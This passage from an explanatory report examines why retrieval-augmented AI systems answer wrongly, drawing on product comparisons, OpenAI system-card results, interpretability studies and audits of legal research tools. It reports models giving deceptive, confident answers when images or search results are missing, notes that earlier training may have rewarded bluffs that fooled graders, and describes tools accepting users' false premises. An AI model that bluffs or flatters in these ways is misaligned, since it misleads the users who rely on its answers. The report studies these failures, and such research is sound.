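Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were factually right, evidently from training knowledge, and 20 were wrong. The error rate was therefore 38 percent, compared with about 2.4 percent on questions that the documents covered. Some of this gap may arise because the 18 facts are unusually obscure. Because training knowledge cannot supply the right answers about private documents, do Rosario and colleagues expect more errors there from a product that never declines to answer, but they did not test any private documents.

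The table's last column uses the previous section's four-point penalty for a wrong answer, though the prompts did not mention the penalty. Do Rosario and colleagues also counted every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, even if it was true. Without that rule, Gemini's score would be about 0.85 and OpenAI's product would still lead. At a penalty of nine points, the rule puts CustomGPT.ai ahead of Gemini, 0.645 to 0.588. If true answers counted as right, Gemini would be ahead of CustomGPT.ai, about 0.70 to 0.67. The rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own documents, but it also favors the researchers' employer.

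The prompts also differed. The researchers instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to rely on the knowledge base and gave them a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such a message with each request, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that their own product had never received the instruction. If anything, this put their product at a disadvantage. Gemini answered nearly every unanswerable question even though it had been told how to decline. The test used a Flash model, from Google's faster and cheaper line, with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold for Google's stronger models.

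The intervals are wide because there were only 54 trials. The real uncertainty is greater than the table shows, because the trials were 18 questions asked three times each and the products seldom changed their answers. Counted by question, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 3 of the 18 and OpenAI's answered 4, which is not a meaningful difference. Gemini's difference from both is far too large to be due to chance.

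The contrast is partly due to how often each product's search returned sources, according to the logs. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times when the knowledge base contained the answer, about one in ten such trials. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources. So it tended to decline when its search found nothing, and it missed many right answers because its search was poor. Google's search attached passages to almost every request, and Google's product answered almost every time.

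Citations were little help in spotting the errors. On questions that the documents covered, 98 percent of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's wrong answers had retrieved passages attached. According to do Rosario and colleagues, these errors usually arise when the search finds text that does not settle the question and the model answers anyway. In earlier trial runs, though, a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures occurred even though the retrieved text contained the right answer.

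### Questions about images that are not there

OpenAI ran a starker version of this test with images instead of documents. It removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, so the only honest response was to say that the image was missing. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

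The improvement followed training aimed at this weakness. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI describes giving the model tasks with missing inputs, broken tools or impossible goals, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. Earlier training may have encouraged bluffing, because a confident bluff sometimes fooled the grader and received a high reward.

The gain did not last. The table shows how often each model responded deceptively, using figures from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 system cards. In the image test, a deceptive response means answering as if the missing chart were there.

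| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, strict output format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool returns only errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

(All the GPT-5 models in the table are the "thinking" versions.)

The GPT-5 card does not separate strict from lenient formats, so the rise from 9 to 34 percent may partly reflect a change in the test. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both results come from the same card. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed even when that left no way to report the missing image. But the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient formats, so strict formats cannot explain the whole increase.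 Deceptive responses in a sample of real ChatGPT use fell from 7.7 to 1.6 percent, so a model can become more honest in ordinary use while getting worse at handling missing inputs.

Access software that accepts only "allow" or "refuse" also imposes a strict format, which is another reason to add the third output described in the previous section.

The browsing test is closer to RAG. Every call to the search tool fails, and the model is supposed to report the failure. The later models did much better than o3 on this test, with rates around 10 percent. An error message clearly shows that the search failed, but RAG can also retrieve a passage on the right subject that omits the answer, with no such sign of failure. The two results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a company should test each kind of failure separately.

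OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in a later model. In a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking asked for much less additional information than GPT-5.2, although their overall health scores were similar. OpenAI says the newer model is worse at seeking context when information may be missing, and names this as one of its main weaknesses.

### Signals to decline that come too late

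In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They found evidence that their internal computation contains a signal that a question is unanswerable, but that this signal often does not stop the models from answering.

Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score for each one, called a logit, which the software then converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin a refusal, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens, which they treated as the start of an answer. They then defined a commit-abstain margin for an input x:

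Δ(x) = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among declining tokens)

If the margin Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The best answering token is e^Δ times as likely as the best declining token. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its best answering token was about 26 times as likely as its best declining token. The margin covers only the first token, but its sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6 percent of cases.

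The study drew 1,000 questions from each of three sets. One includes questions that nobody can answer definitively. Another, SQuAD 2.0, pairs some questions with passages that look relevant but lack the answer. The third, MuSiQue, has questions that require several facts, and its unanswerable questions lack a supporting document. The unanswerable questions in the last two sets closely resemble failed searches in a RAG system.

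When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time. Before generating any text, the models therefore had usable information about whether the answer was missing. Even so, the margin favored answering in 27 percent of unanswerable cases, ranging from 11 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

To find where this preference arises, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that a model's final internal state is a sum of outputs from many components. These are attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The margin can then also be written as a sum, where vₖ is the contribution of component k and κ collects a few fixed terms:

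Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

A large contribution does not prove that a component matters to the decision, so the researchers also intervened. They gave every component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and adjusted only the gates:

1. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, they tuned them again with added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed closed, they labeled its component abstention-promoting.
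3. They returned to the same starting point and applied pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open, they labeled its component commitment-promoting.

Most gates moved in the direction of the pressure, which marked their components as irrelevant. The remaining components, typically about 5 percent of the total, form the study's "commit-abstain circuit".

A model processes its input through a stack of layers. Components that favor answering were concentrated in the earlier layers, and those that favor declining came later. About two thirds of the way through, the share of answering components that had appeared was more than twice the share of declining components. Even when a model declined, the running total of their contributions favored answering through about 80 percent of the layers and only then dropped sharply. When a model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about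 90 percent, and the late drop was too small to make it decline.

The researchers also amplified each group of components. Moderately amplifying the declining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that were answered from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised the share of answerable questions that were refused from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Extremely amplifying the answering components almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but amplifying the declining components a thousandfold still left a substantial share of unanswerable questions answered. This supports the view that the signals to decline are too weak as well as late.

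Removing the components labelled as promoting answers mostly turned refusals into answers, whereas the label implies that the model should have declined more often. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components also carry the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, and that removing them destroys it. The pattern of a late and weak correction may well be right, but the study does not establish what each component does.

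### A small added policy

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide from the contributions of the circuit's components whether the model should answer. The network made the right decision for 81.4 percent of questions, compared with 69.2 percent when relying on the sign of the margin. A network of the same kind that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4 percent. The circuit therefore seems to contain information that is partly lost when the model adds all the contributions together.

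Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent of answerable questions. The baseline figures imply that half of the test questions were unanswerable. If so, the model wrongly answered about 25 percent of the unanswerable questions, down only slightly from about 30 percent. An access assistant would therefore make many fewer pointless referrals to a person but invent only modestly fewer rules. A stricter cut-off could reduce invented rules further but bring back some of the pointless referrals.

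The policy also beat the margin alone on two sets of questions it had not seen in training. It did so for all ten models and for two larger ones, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. The average gain was 6.9 points, and 6.3 points for the two larger models. The researchers had to locate the circuit and train the policy separately for each of the two larger models, so they showed that the method works at that size but did not show that one policy can work for every model.

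Within each model family, the margin generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in the larger model. The problem could therefore shrink as models grow, but tests on models of 3 to 35 billion parameters cannot show whether it disappears. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and they are trained differently, so the 27 percent figure is not an estimate for them. OpenAI's missing-image results suggest that training can matter more than size, since the rate under a strict format rose from 34 to 89 percent between two successive versions.

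The product comparison and OpenAI's tests show that commercial models also answer when their input lacks the answer. Whether they do so for the same internal reason is unknown. Their developers could find out by repeating the gating experiment, which requires access to a model's internal activations. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet normally lacks this access, so it could not add such a policy itself.

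## Experiments with outdated, conflicting and look-alike documents

A search can also return a passage that answers the question clearly but wrongly, because the rule has lapsed or the record belongs to another year. The withdrawn payroll policy is one example, and nothing in it shows that the company has replaced it. Such a passage does contain an answer, so training a model to decline when the text lacks one doesn't help.

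### A right answer overturned by one old document

Expert advice sometimes reverses. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent that required judges to defer to federal agencies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each comes with a question, the current answer and the previously correct answer.

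The researchers first asked a model each question with no document and kept only the questions it got right. They then asked again with one outdated document in the input and calculated

P = (right answers that became wrong with the document) / (right answers without it)

This measure leaves out mistakes that the model would have made anyway. An automatic grader judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 92.5 percent of a sample of 200. Each "document" was a single line with a year and a recommendation, so the model had none of the surrounding text that might hint at a real document's age.

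The wording around the outdated line greatly changed the share of correct medical answers that the line overturned in two small open models, as the table shows. The header either gave only the year or labeled the text the "most current" documentation. The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge.

| Header | Told to follow the document | Qwen 2.5 7B (51 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) |
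|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | No | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral header, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. Without the instruction, the false "most current" label raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 percent. A company that describes its knowledge base as current in the assistant's prompt gives the same false label to every old policy in that knowledge base.

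The next table covers all four fields and adds two larger models. It uses the harshest condition, which includes both the "most current" header and the instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

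Larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones, losing more of their right answers in medicine but fewer in software. Of the four subjects, platform policy is probably the closest to a company's internal rules. In that subject, with the neutral header and no instruction, the outdated line overturned 41 percent of Qwen 7B's right answers and 15 percent of Llama 8B's, although these figures come from only 37 and 48 questions, respectively.

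GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 92 to 100 percent of the questions correctly without a document, depending on the field. One outdated document, apparently combined with the instruction to follow it, overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The software and platform policy samples are so small that they show only that the problem exists.

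Removing retrieval would not solve the problem. Without documents, 12 models got 61 to 90 percent of the recent medical reversals right, compared with 88 to 100 percent of 33 long-settled ones. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical document, the models kept all their right answers and corrected 97 to 100 percent of the others. The models therefore used current documents very well, but they also often followed outdated ones.

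### Whether the model only did as it was told

A company's rules may differ from common practice, so it has good reason to tell its assistant to trust the documents over training knowledge. Arguably, a model that follows an old document under that instruction has done what the user asked, and the rates of 66 and 75 percent measure how often models obey the instruction.

That is a fair reading of those two figures, but it doesn't explain the 30 and 37 percent under neutral wording, where nobody told the models to prefer the document. Users also want the rule that applies now. Last year's rule doesn't help an employee who asks whether a contractor may open the payroll folder, even if the assistant repeats it faithfully.

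Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the two small models could recognize outdated advice. In separate prompts that gave the document's date and the evaluation date, they asked the models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labeled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded. When told to follow the documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had originally answered correctly. Qwen labeled most of the outdated recommendations as uncertain. When given documents it had labeled uncertain, it changed 36 of 49 right answers to wrong ones.

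This evidence that the models were knowingly disobedient or careless is weaker than it first appears. Llama also labeled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so its label is a poor guide to whether a particular document is outdated. The models also could not see their own labels when they answered.

The objection is strongest for private rules. A model can compare an old guideline on beta-blockers with what it learned in training, but it has learned nothing about one company's payroll folder. If the only policy retrieved has been withdrawn and isn't marked as such, even an ideal model could not detect that it has lapsed, so the company has to supply that information.

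### Dates and the end of validity

To test whether supplying a date is enough, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. They changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, and kept the old document, the question and the two answer options the same. In the payroll example, the model would read the older policy and answer once as of January 15, 2026, when the policy still applied, and once as of February 15, when it did not.

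The measure is the gap between two rates:

G = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has lapsed)

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In one version of the test the prompt gave only the dates. In two others it also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

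| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen 72B made the required switch in 6 of the 50 cases when given only dates, and in all 50 when the end of validity was stated.

The poor results in the first column are partly due to missing information. A model given a policy from 2024 and a question from 2026 can't tell whether anyone replaced the policy in between unless it learned of the change in training. When the prompt states the policy's end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The large models did this almost perfectly, but the small ones still failed in most cases. A company that uses a small model should therefore have ordinary software compare the dates and remove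 expired passages before the model reads them.

Either approach needs an end date for each passage. In the payroll example, splitting the older policy separated its end date from the rule.

### Tracing the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues then examined how the date of the question affects the answer inside the two large models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's internal state. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question. They copied the internal states of the date's tokens from the run where the document was valid into the run where it had lapsed, and measured how far the logits shifted towards the old answer. They used 20 questions per model, all chosen from cases where the model's preference had correctly changed with the date.

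The swap shifted the balance by 23.08 logits in Qwen 72B and 7.82 in Llama 70B, almost exactly as much as changing the date in the prompt had (23.07 and 7.78). As a control, the researchers copied the states around the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, and this shifted the balance by no more than 0.04.

These numbers come from a swap at the first layer, where a token's state contains little beyond the token itself. Such a swap is close to editing the date in the prompt, so a complete transfer is unsurprising. The researchers learned more by following the effect through the later layers to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Three quarters of the effect had arrived there by layer 39 of 80 in Llama, and 80 percent by layer 63 of 80 in Qwen. In both models, attention heads accounted for the effect's first clear appearance there.

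The researchers picked the most influential heads using ten of the questions and tested them on the other ten, where eight of ten heads in Qwen and seven of fifteen in Llama had a significant effect. The same heads contributed when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold. The models therefore seem to judge validity with a general mechanism for comparing quantities. This fits the earlier results, because without an end date in the prompt, the mechanism has nothing to compare with the date of the question.

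Measurements in the two small models are harder to interpret. The outdated line lowered the right answer's score mostly in the second half of the layers. This drop stayed nearly constant however the prompt was worded, but the share of overturned answers more than doubled with the strongest wording, so the internal measure does not capture what makes the instruction so effective. The researchers also tried to correct the answers by pushing Qwen 7B's internal state towards current ones, but this rescued at most 2 of 14 overturned medical answers, no better than pushing it in random directions.

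### Old and new versions side by side

In the experiments so far, the model had only the old document to read. In practice, a search often returns the old and new versions together, as in the payroll example. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this situation from monthly copies of Wikipedia made between June and November 2024. Software found sentences whose facts had changed from one month to the next, and a language model turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in their tests.

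The prompts made the task easier by stating the current date and when each passage was last modified, and by instructing the models to prioritize the most recent information. The table compares two sets of seven passages, both of which include the current passage. In the first set, the other six passages are on similar subjects but irrelevant. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of those six.

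| Model | Right, without → with the outdated passage | Wrong, without → with the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% → 79.8% | 4.6% → 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% → 70.0% | 6.0% → 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% → 54.3% | 4.6% → 20.9% |

A single outdated passage more than tripled every model's wrong answers. Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 70B's right answers by less than half a point.

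The order of the passages also affected the error rate, but the better order depended on the model. Llama 70B was wrong 11 percent of the time with the newest passage first and 22 percent with the oldest first. Qwen 7B did worse with the newest first, with an error rate of 41 percent compared with 16 percent for the oldest first. A company would therefore have to test its own model rather than rely on a general rule about order.

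Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which passage was current. Llama 70B answered wrongly in 4 percent of cases when it classified both passages correctly, and in 73 percent when it misclassified both. Some questions may make both tasks harder, so this doesn't prove that better recognition of current passages would prevent the errors. The models are also old now. The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article, with nearly the same wording, so the test is closer to searching a folder of successive company policies than to searching the open web.

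### Ranking newer documents higher

A search system could rank old documents lower so that the model rarely receives them. In the HoH benchmark, an ordinary keyword search put a current passage among the first five results for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. Adding a penalty for age reduced the outdated figure to 50 percent, but it also reduced the current figure to 70 percent.

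Ahmed and colleagues tested a different rule, which takes the four passages closest in meaning to the question and reorders them by the score

s = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × I

Here, r is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest year in the index is 0 and the newest is 1. I is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

In the payroll example, the older policy had a similarity of 0.96 and the current one 0.94. If the documents in the index run from 2016 to 2026, the older policy dates from 2024, and neither policy mentions a replacement, the older policy scores 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88 and the current one 0.47 + 0.50 = 0.97, so the current policy ranks first. But if somebody re-uploads the old file in 2026 and the system records the upload date, the older policy scores 0.98 and returns to the top.

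The experiment used one current and two outdated documents per question. In the study, a "poisoned" answer is one that an outdated document made wrong. These were the shares of poisoned answers when all dates were correct.

| Field and model | Ranked by similarity only | With the recency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
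| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The rule lowered the rates by 4.6 to 10.0 points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse, and none of the changes was significant. With wrong dates, the rule never selected the current document in any of the four fields, which is worse than ranking by similarity alone.

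In an earlier, idealized version of the test, simply preferring the newest document cut GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 out of 66 to none. The researchers don't consider this a realistic estimate.

### Retrieval by version

Even if every document is dated correctly, the newest one isn't always the right one. Someone may need the manual for older software installed on a particular server. Developers also often maintain several versions in parallel, so the documentation for Python 3.6.15, for example, is more recent than that for Python 3.8.10.

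*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question about PyTorch, a programming library. Version 2.1 added a setting called "bias" to one of the library's components. When a user asks for its default value in version 2.0, ordinary retrieval ranks the page for 2.0 last of seven, because the pages for later versions all discuss the setting and the number "2.0" has little influence on the question's vector. The model therefore receives pages about a setting that doesn't exist in the user's version.

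VersionRAG organizes the knowledge base by document and version before anyone asks a question. It then works as follows:

1. It records on every passage which document and version it comes from, and stores the versions of each document in order.
2. It compares each version with the next and stores the differences as separate change records, which a language model describes in words.
3. When a question arrives, a language model works out whether the user wants a fact from a version, a list of versions or a change between versions.
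4. For a fact, the system searches only the passages from the right version. For a change, it looks up the change records.

The change records help with questions such as "When was this feature added?" There may be no passage that states the answer, so it has to be found by comparing the first version whose documentation describes the feature with the version before it. "When did contractors lose access to the payroll folder?" would be a similar question if the new policy didn't mention the old rule.

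Stuhlmann and colleagues tested the system with 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents and 547 questions about 355 versions of five UK laws. The table gives the range of accuracy across four language models.

| System | Software | UK legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 34.3–57.6% | 20.7–26.0% |
| Versions, but no change records | 78.8–87.4% | 64.5–70.4% |
| Versions and change records | 84.2–94.4% | 67.6–74.8% |

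Most of the gain came from recording the versions, which raised accuracy on software by 21 to 47 points. This gain did not require the elaborate graph database in which VersionRAG stores them. With GPT-5.4 mini, a simple filter on the document and version labels reached 85.5 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for the graph without change records, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a company with a manageable number of policies, such a filter is inexpensive and has a large benefit.

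The change records added another 5 to 8 points on software overall, and 28 points on average for changes that no document states. Without these records, about 88 percent of the failures on questions about changes were confident wrong answers rather than abstentions.

Gaps in the archive made the answers less precise. The researchers removed about three quarters of the versions and asked 107 of these questions again. The share of answers that named the exact version in which a change occurred fell from 82 percent to 20 percent. But in 85 percent of cases, the system correctly identified the two remaining versions between which the change had happened.

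The tests do not quite match an access decision. Language models wrote the questions, and many of the questions named a version. An employee who asks about the payroll folder expects the rule in force today. A company can publish a policy weeks before it takes effect, so the latest version isn't necessarily the valid one. Stuhlmann and colleagues leave the dates on which laws take effect to future work, and their system can't yet convert a calendar date into a version, which an access assistant would need to do.

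### Records that look alike

Annual accounts, contract revisions and customer files can be nearly identical even when none is outdated. Ben Faircloth of Seekr, a US company that sells AI software, tested two models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Sugue (2026) reported the results in November in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*.

| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
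|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% right | 92.5% right |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The third row has by far the largest loss, mostly because the search selected the wrong record. In the second row, the models were given the right statement, but Llama still got a net eight more questions wrong and Qwen a net four more. With only 80 questions, Qwen's four extra errors could be chance. According to Sugue, Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and found that the models had relied on a plausible statement from another year.

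Seekr has a commercial interest in this finding. It launched SeekrGuard, a product that evaluates and certifies AI models (Seekr, 2025), and its *Resource Center* promotes "explainable AI" to businesses and the military. The result is still plausible, since it agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found for successive versions of Wikipedia articles. However, both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

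Unrelated text can also weaken the influence of the right passage. Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, gave models a company's financial information, including a disclosed risk, and asked for an investment judgment. Liu kept this information the same but increased the amount of unrelated text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still find the disclosure accurately when asked about it directly, but its effect on their judgment shrank until it was indistinguishable from random variation. The same happened with more capable models, but only after more unrelated text was added.

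An assistant could therefore pass a company's test by quoting the clause that bars contractors, then ignore that clause when deciding a request. Liu found that restating the relevant facts in a structured form right next to the decision restored their influence on it, while summarizing the text piece by piece tended to lose them.

### Documents that contradict each other

In the examples above, only one document was right for the question. Sources can also disagree when nothing shows which one is right, such as when two departments publish different rules for the same folder. Ordinary RAG has no step for handling such conflicts. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) warns that the model may merge incompatible claims, favor a passage near the top of the list or give a confident answer that the sources don't justify.

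It is much less clear how often a model tells the reader about the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues sorted answers into right, uncertain and wrong, but did not separately count those that mentioned both versions. Their results suggest that a strong model seldom expresses doubt openly. When the seven passages included a current and an outdated one, Llama 70B gave an uncertain answer only 4 percent of the time, although it was wrong 16 percent of the time.

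Hossain and colleagues propose measuring the disagreement before the main model writes anything. A smaller model reads each passage, extracts the answer it supports and gives that answer an evidence score e of zero or more. With M candidate answers, and Σe as the passage's total evidence, the scores become degrees of belief b and a remaining uncertainty u:

b = e / (Σe + M)  and  u = M / (Σe + M)

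Suppose the two candidate answers are "contractors may not open the folder" and "contractors may open it with approval", and each payroll policy supports a different one with an evidence score of 8. Each passage then has a belief of 8/10 = 0.8 in its answer and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict K is the sum of the products of beliefs in different answers, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

A classic rule for combining evidence, from Dempster–Shafer theory, discards this conflict and scales up what is left. The two answers come out equal, at 0.44 each, and the uncertainty is only 0.11. The new method transfers some or all of the conflict to the uncertainty instead:

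u(combined) = u₁ × u₂ + λ × K

If λ is 1, the combined uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, compared with 0.04 if both passages had supported the same answer. The system uses the combined uncertainty to decide whether to answer directly, explain that the sources disagree, or decline.

Hossain and colleagues compared the method with Corrective RAG, an earlier design that checks the quality of retrieved passages, on ambiguous questions from the public benchmark CRAG. Hallucinations fell from 45.3 to an estimated 34.8 percent, and the share of conflicts resolved rose from 35.2 to 51.2 percent. The method relies on a small language model to score the evidence correctly. For the two payroll policies, it could warn the employee that the documents disagree, but the scores don't show which policy is in force.

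## Audits of products in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents that a model would read. Auditors of finished products usually cannot do this. They ask a product questions as a customer would and grade the answers. This measures the errors that users encounter, but the auditors often have to infer whether an error came from the search or the model. Published error rates range from about 6 to 90 percent, largely because the auditors asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

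### Legal research tools in 2024

By 2023, American courts had reprimanded lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, then released assistants that search their own legal databases, and presented retrieval as the solution. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

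Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research assistants with 202 questions in spring 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand to show that they had not kept only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, gave the same overall label to 85 percent of a sample of 48 answers.

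The study grades each answer separately for correctness, which is whether it is true and relevant, and groundedness, which is whether its citations support it. One example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer is yes, under the 2015 case *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
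| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | **Hallucination** |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | **Hallucination** |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

Here, a "grounded" answer must be supported by the retrieved text, and the law it cites must also apply. An answer that accurately reports an overruled case therefore counts as a hallucination.

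| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

Ask Practical Law AI appears to match Lexis+ AI on hallucinations only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by in-house lawyers instead of the full body of cases and statutes. About half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make at least one error.

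All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than one from GPT-4.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and work out likely causes of the hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent.

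| Cause | Example | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Law that does not apply | Asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | Westlaw's tool presented a defendant's announcement as the court's own position | 28% | 61% | 49% |
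| Agreeing with a mistaken user | Practical Law's tool accepted a false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage and added more false details | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search could have prevented many of the Lexis+ AI errors, but Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant material and then misread it. In several answers it reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

Overruled cases caused the kind of error described in the previous section. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as valid and cited the decision that had overruled that case. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and hides any case flagged as overruled, which would leave lawyers without a citation when they most need to check one.

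### The legal tools since 2024

These figures are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a law and technology website, points out that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August. According to the article, Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests had shown a lower hallucination rate, and LexisNexis responded that it promised real linked citations, not perfection. The article also quotes a legal technology blog's objection that the vendors relied on internal data they had not made public.

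The newer tools can still mislead. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The lawyer had left it to his staff to check the software's output. The cases he cited were real, but the court held that this did not excuse him.

The briefs were misgrounded, in the study's terms, but they would have passed any check that the cited cases exist. A promise of real citations therefore gives little protection against such errors, though a single case can't show how often they happen.

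### AI Overviews, claim by claim

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reach more than two billion people. Google has said that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on retrieved pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested this on a large scale between March 13 and April 21, 2026:

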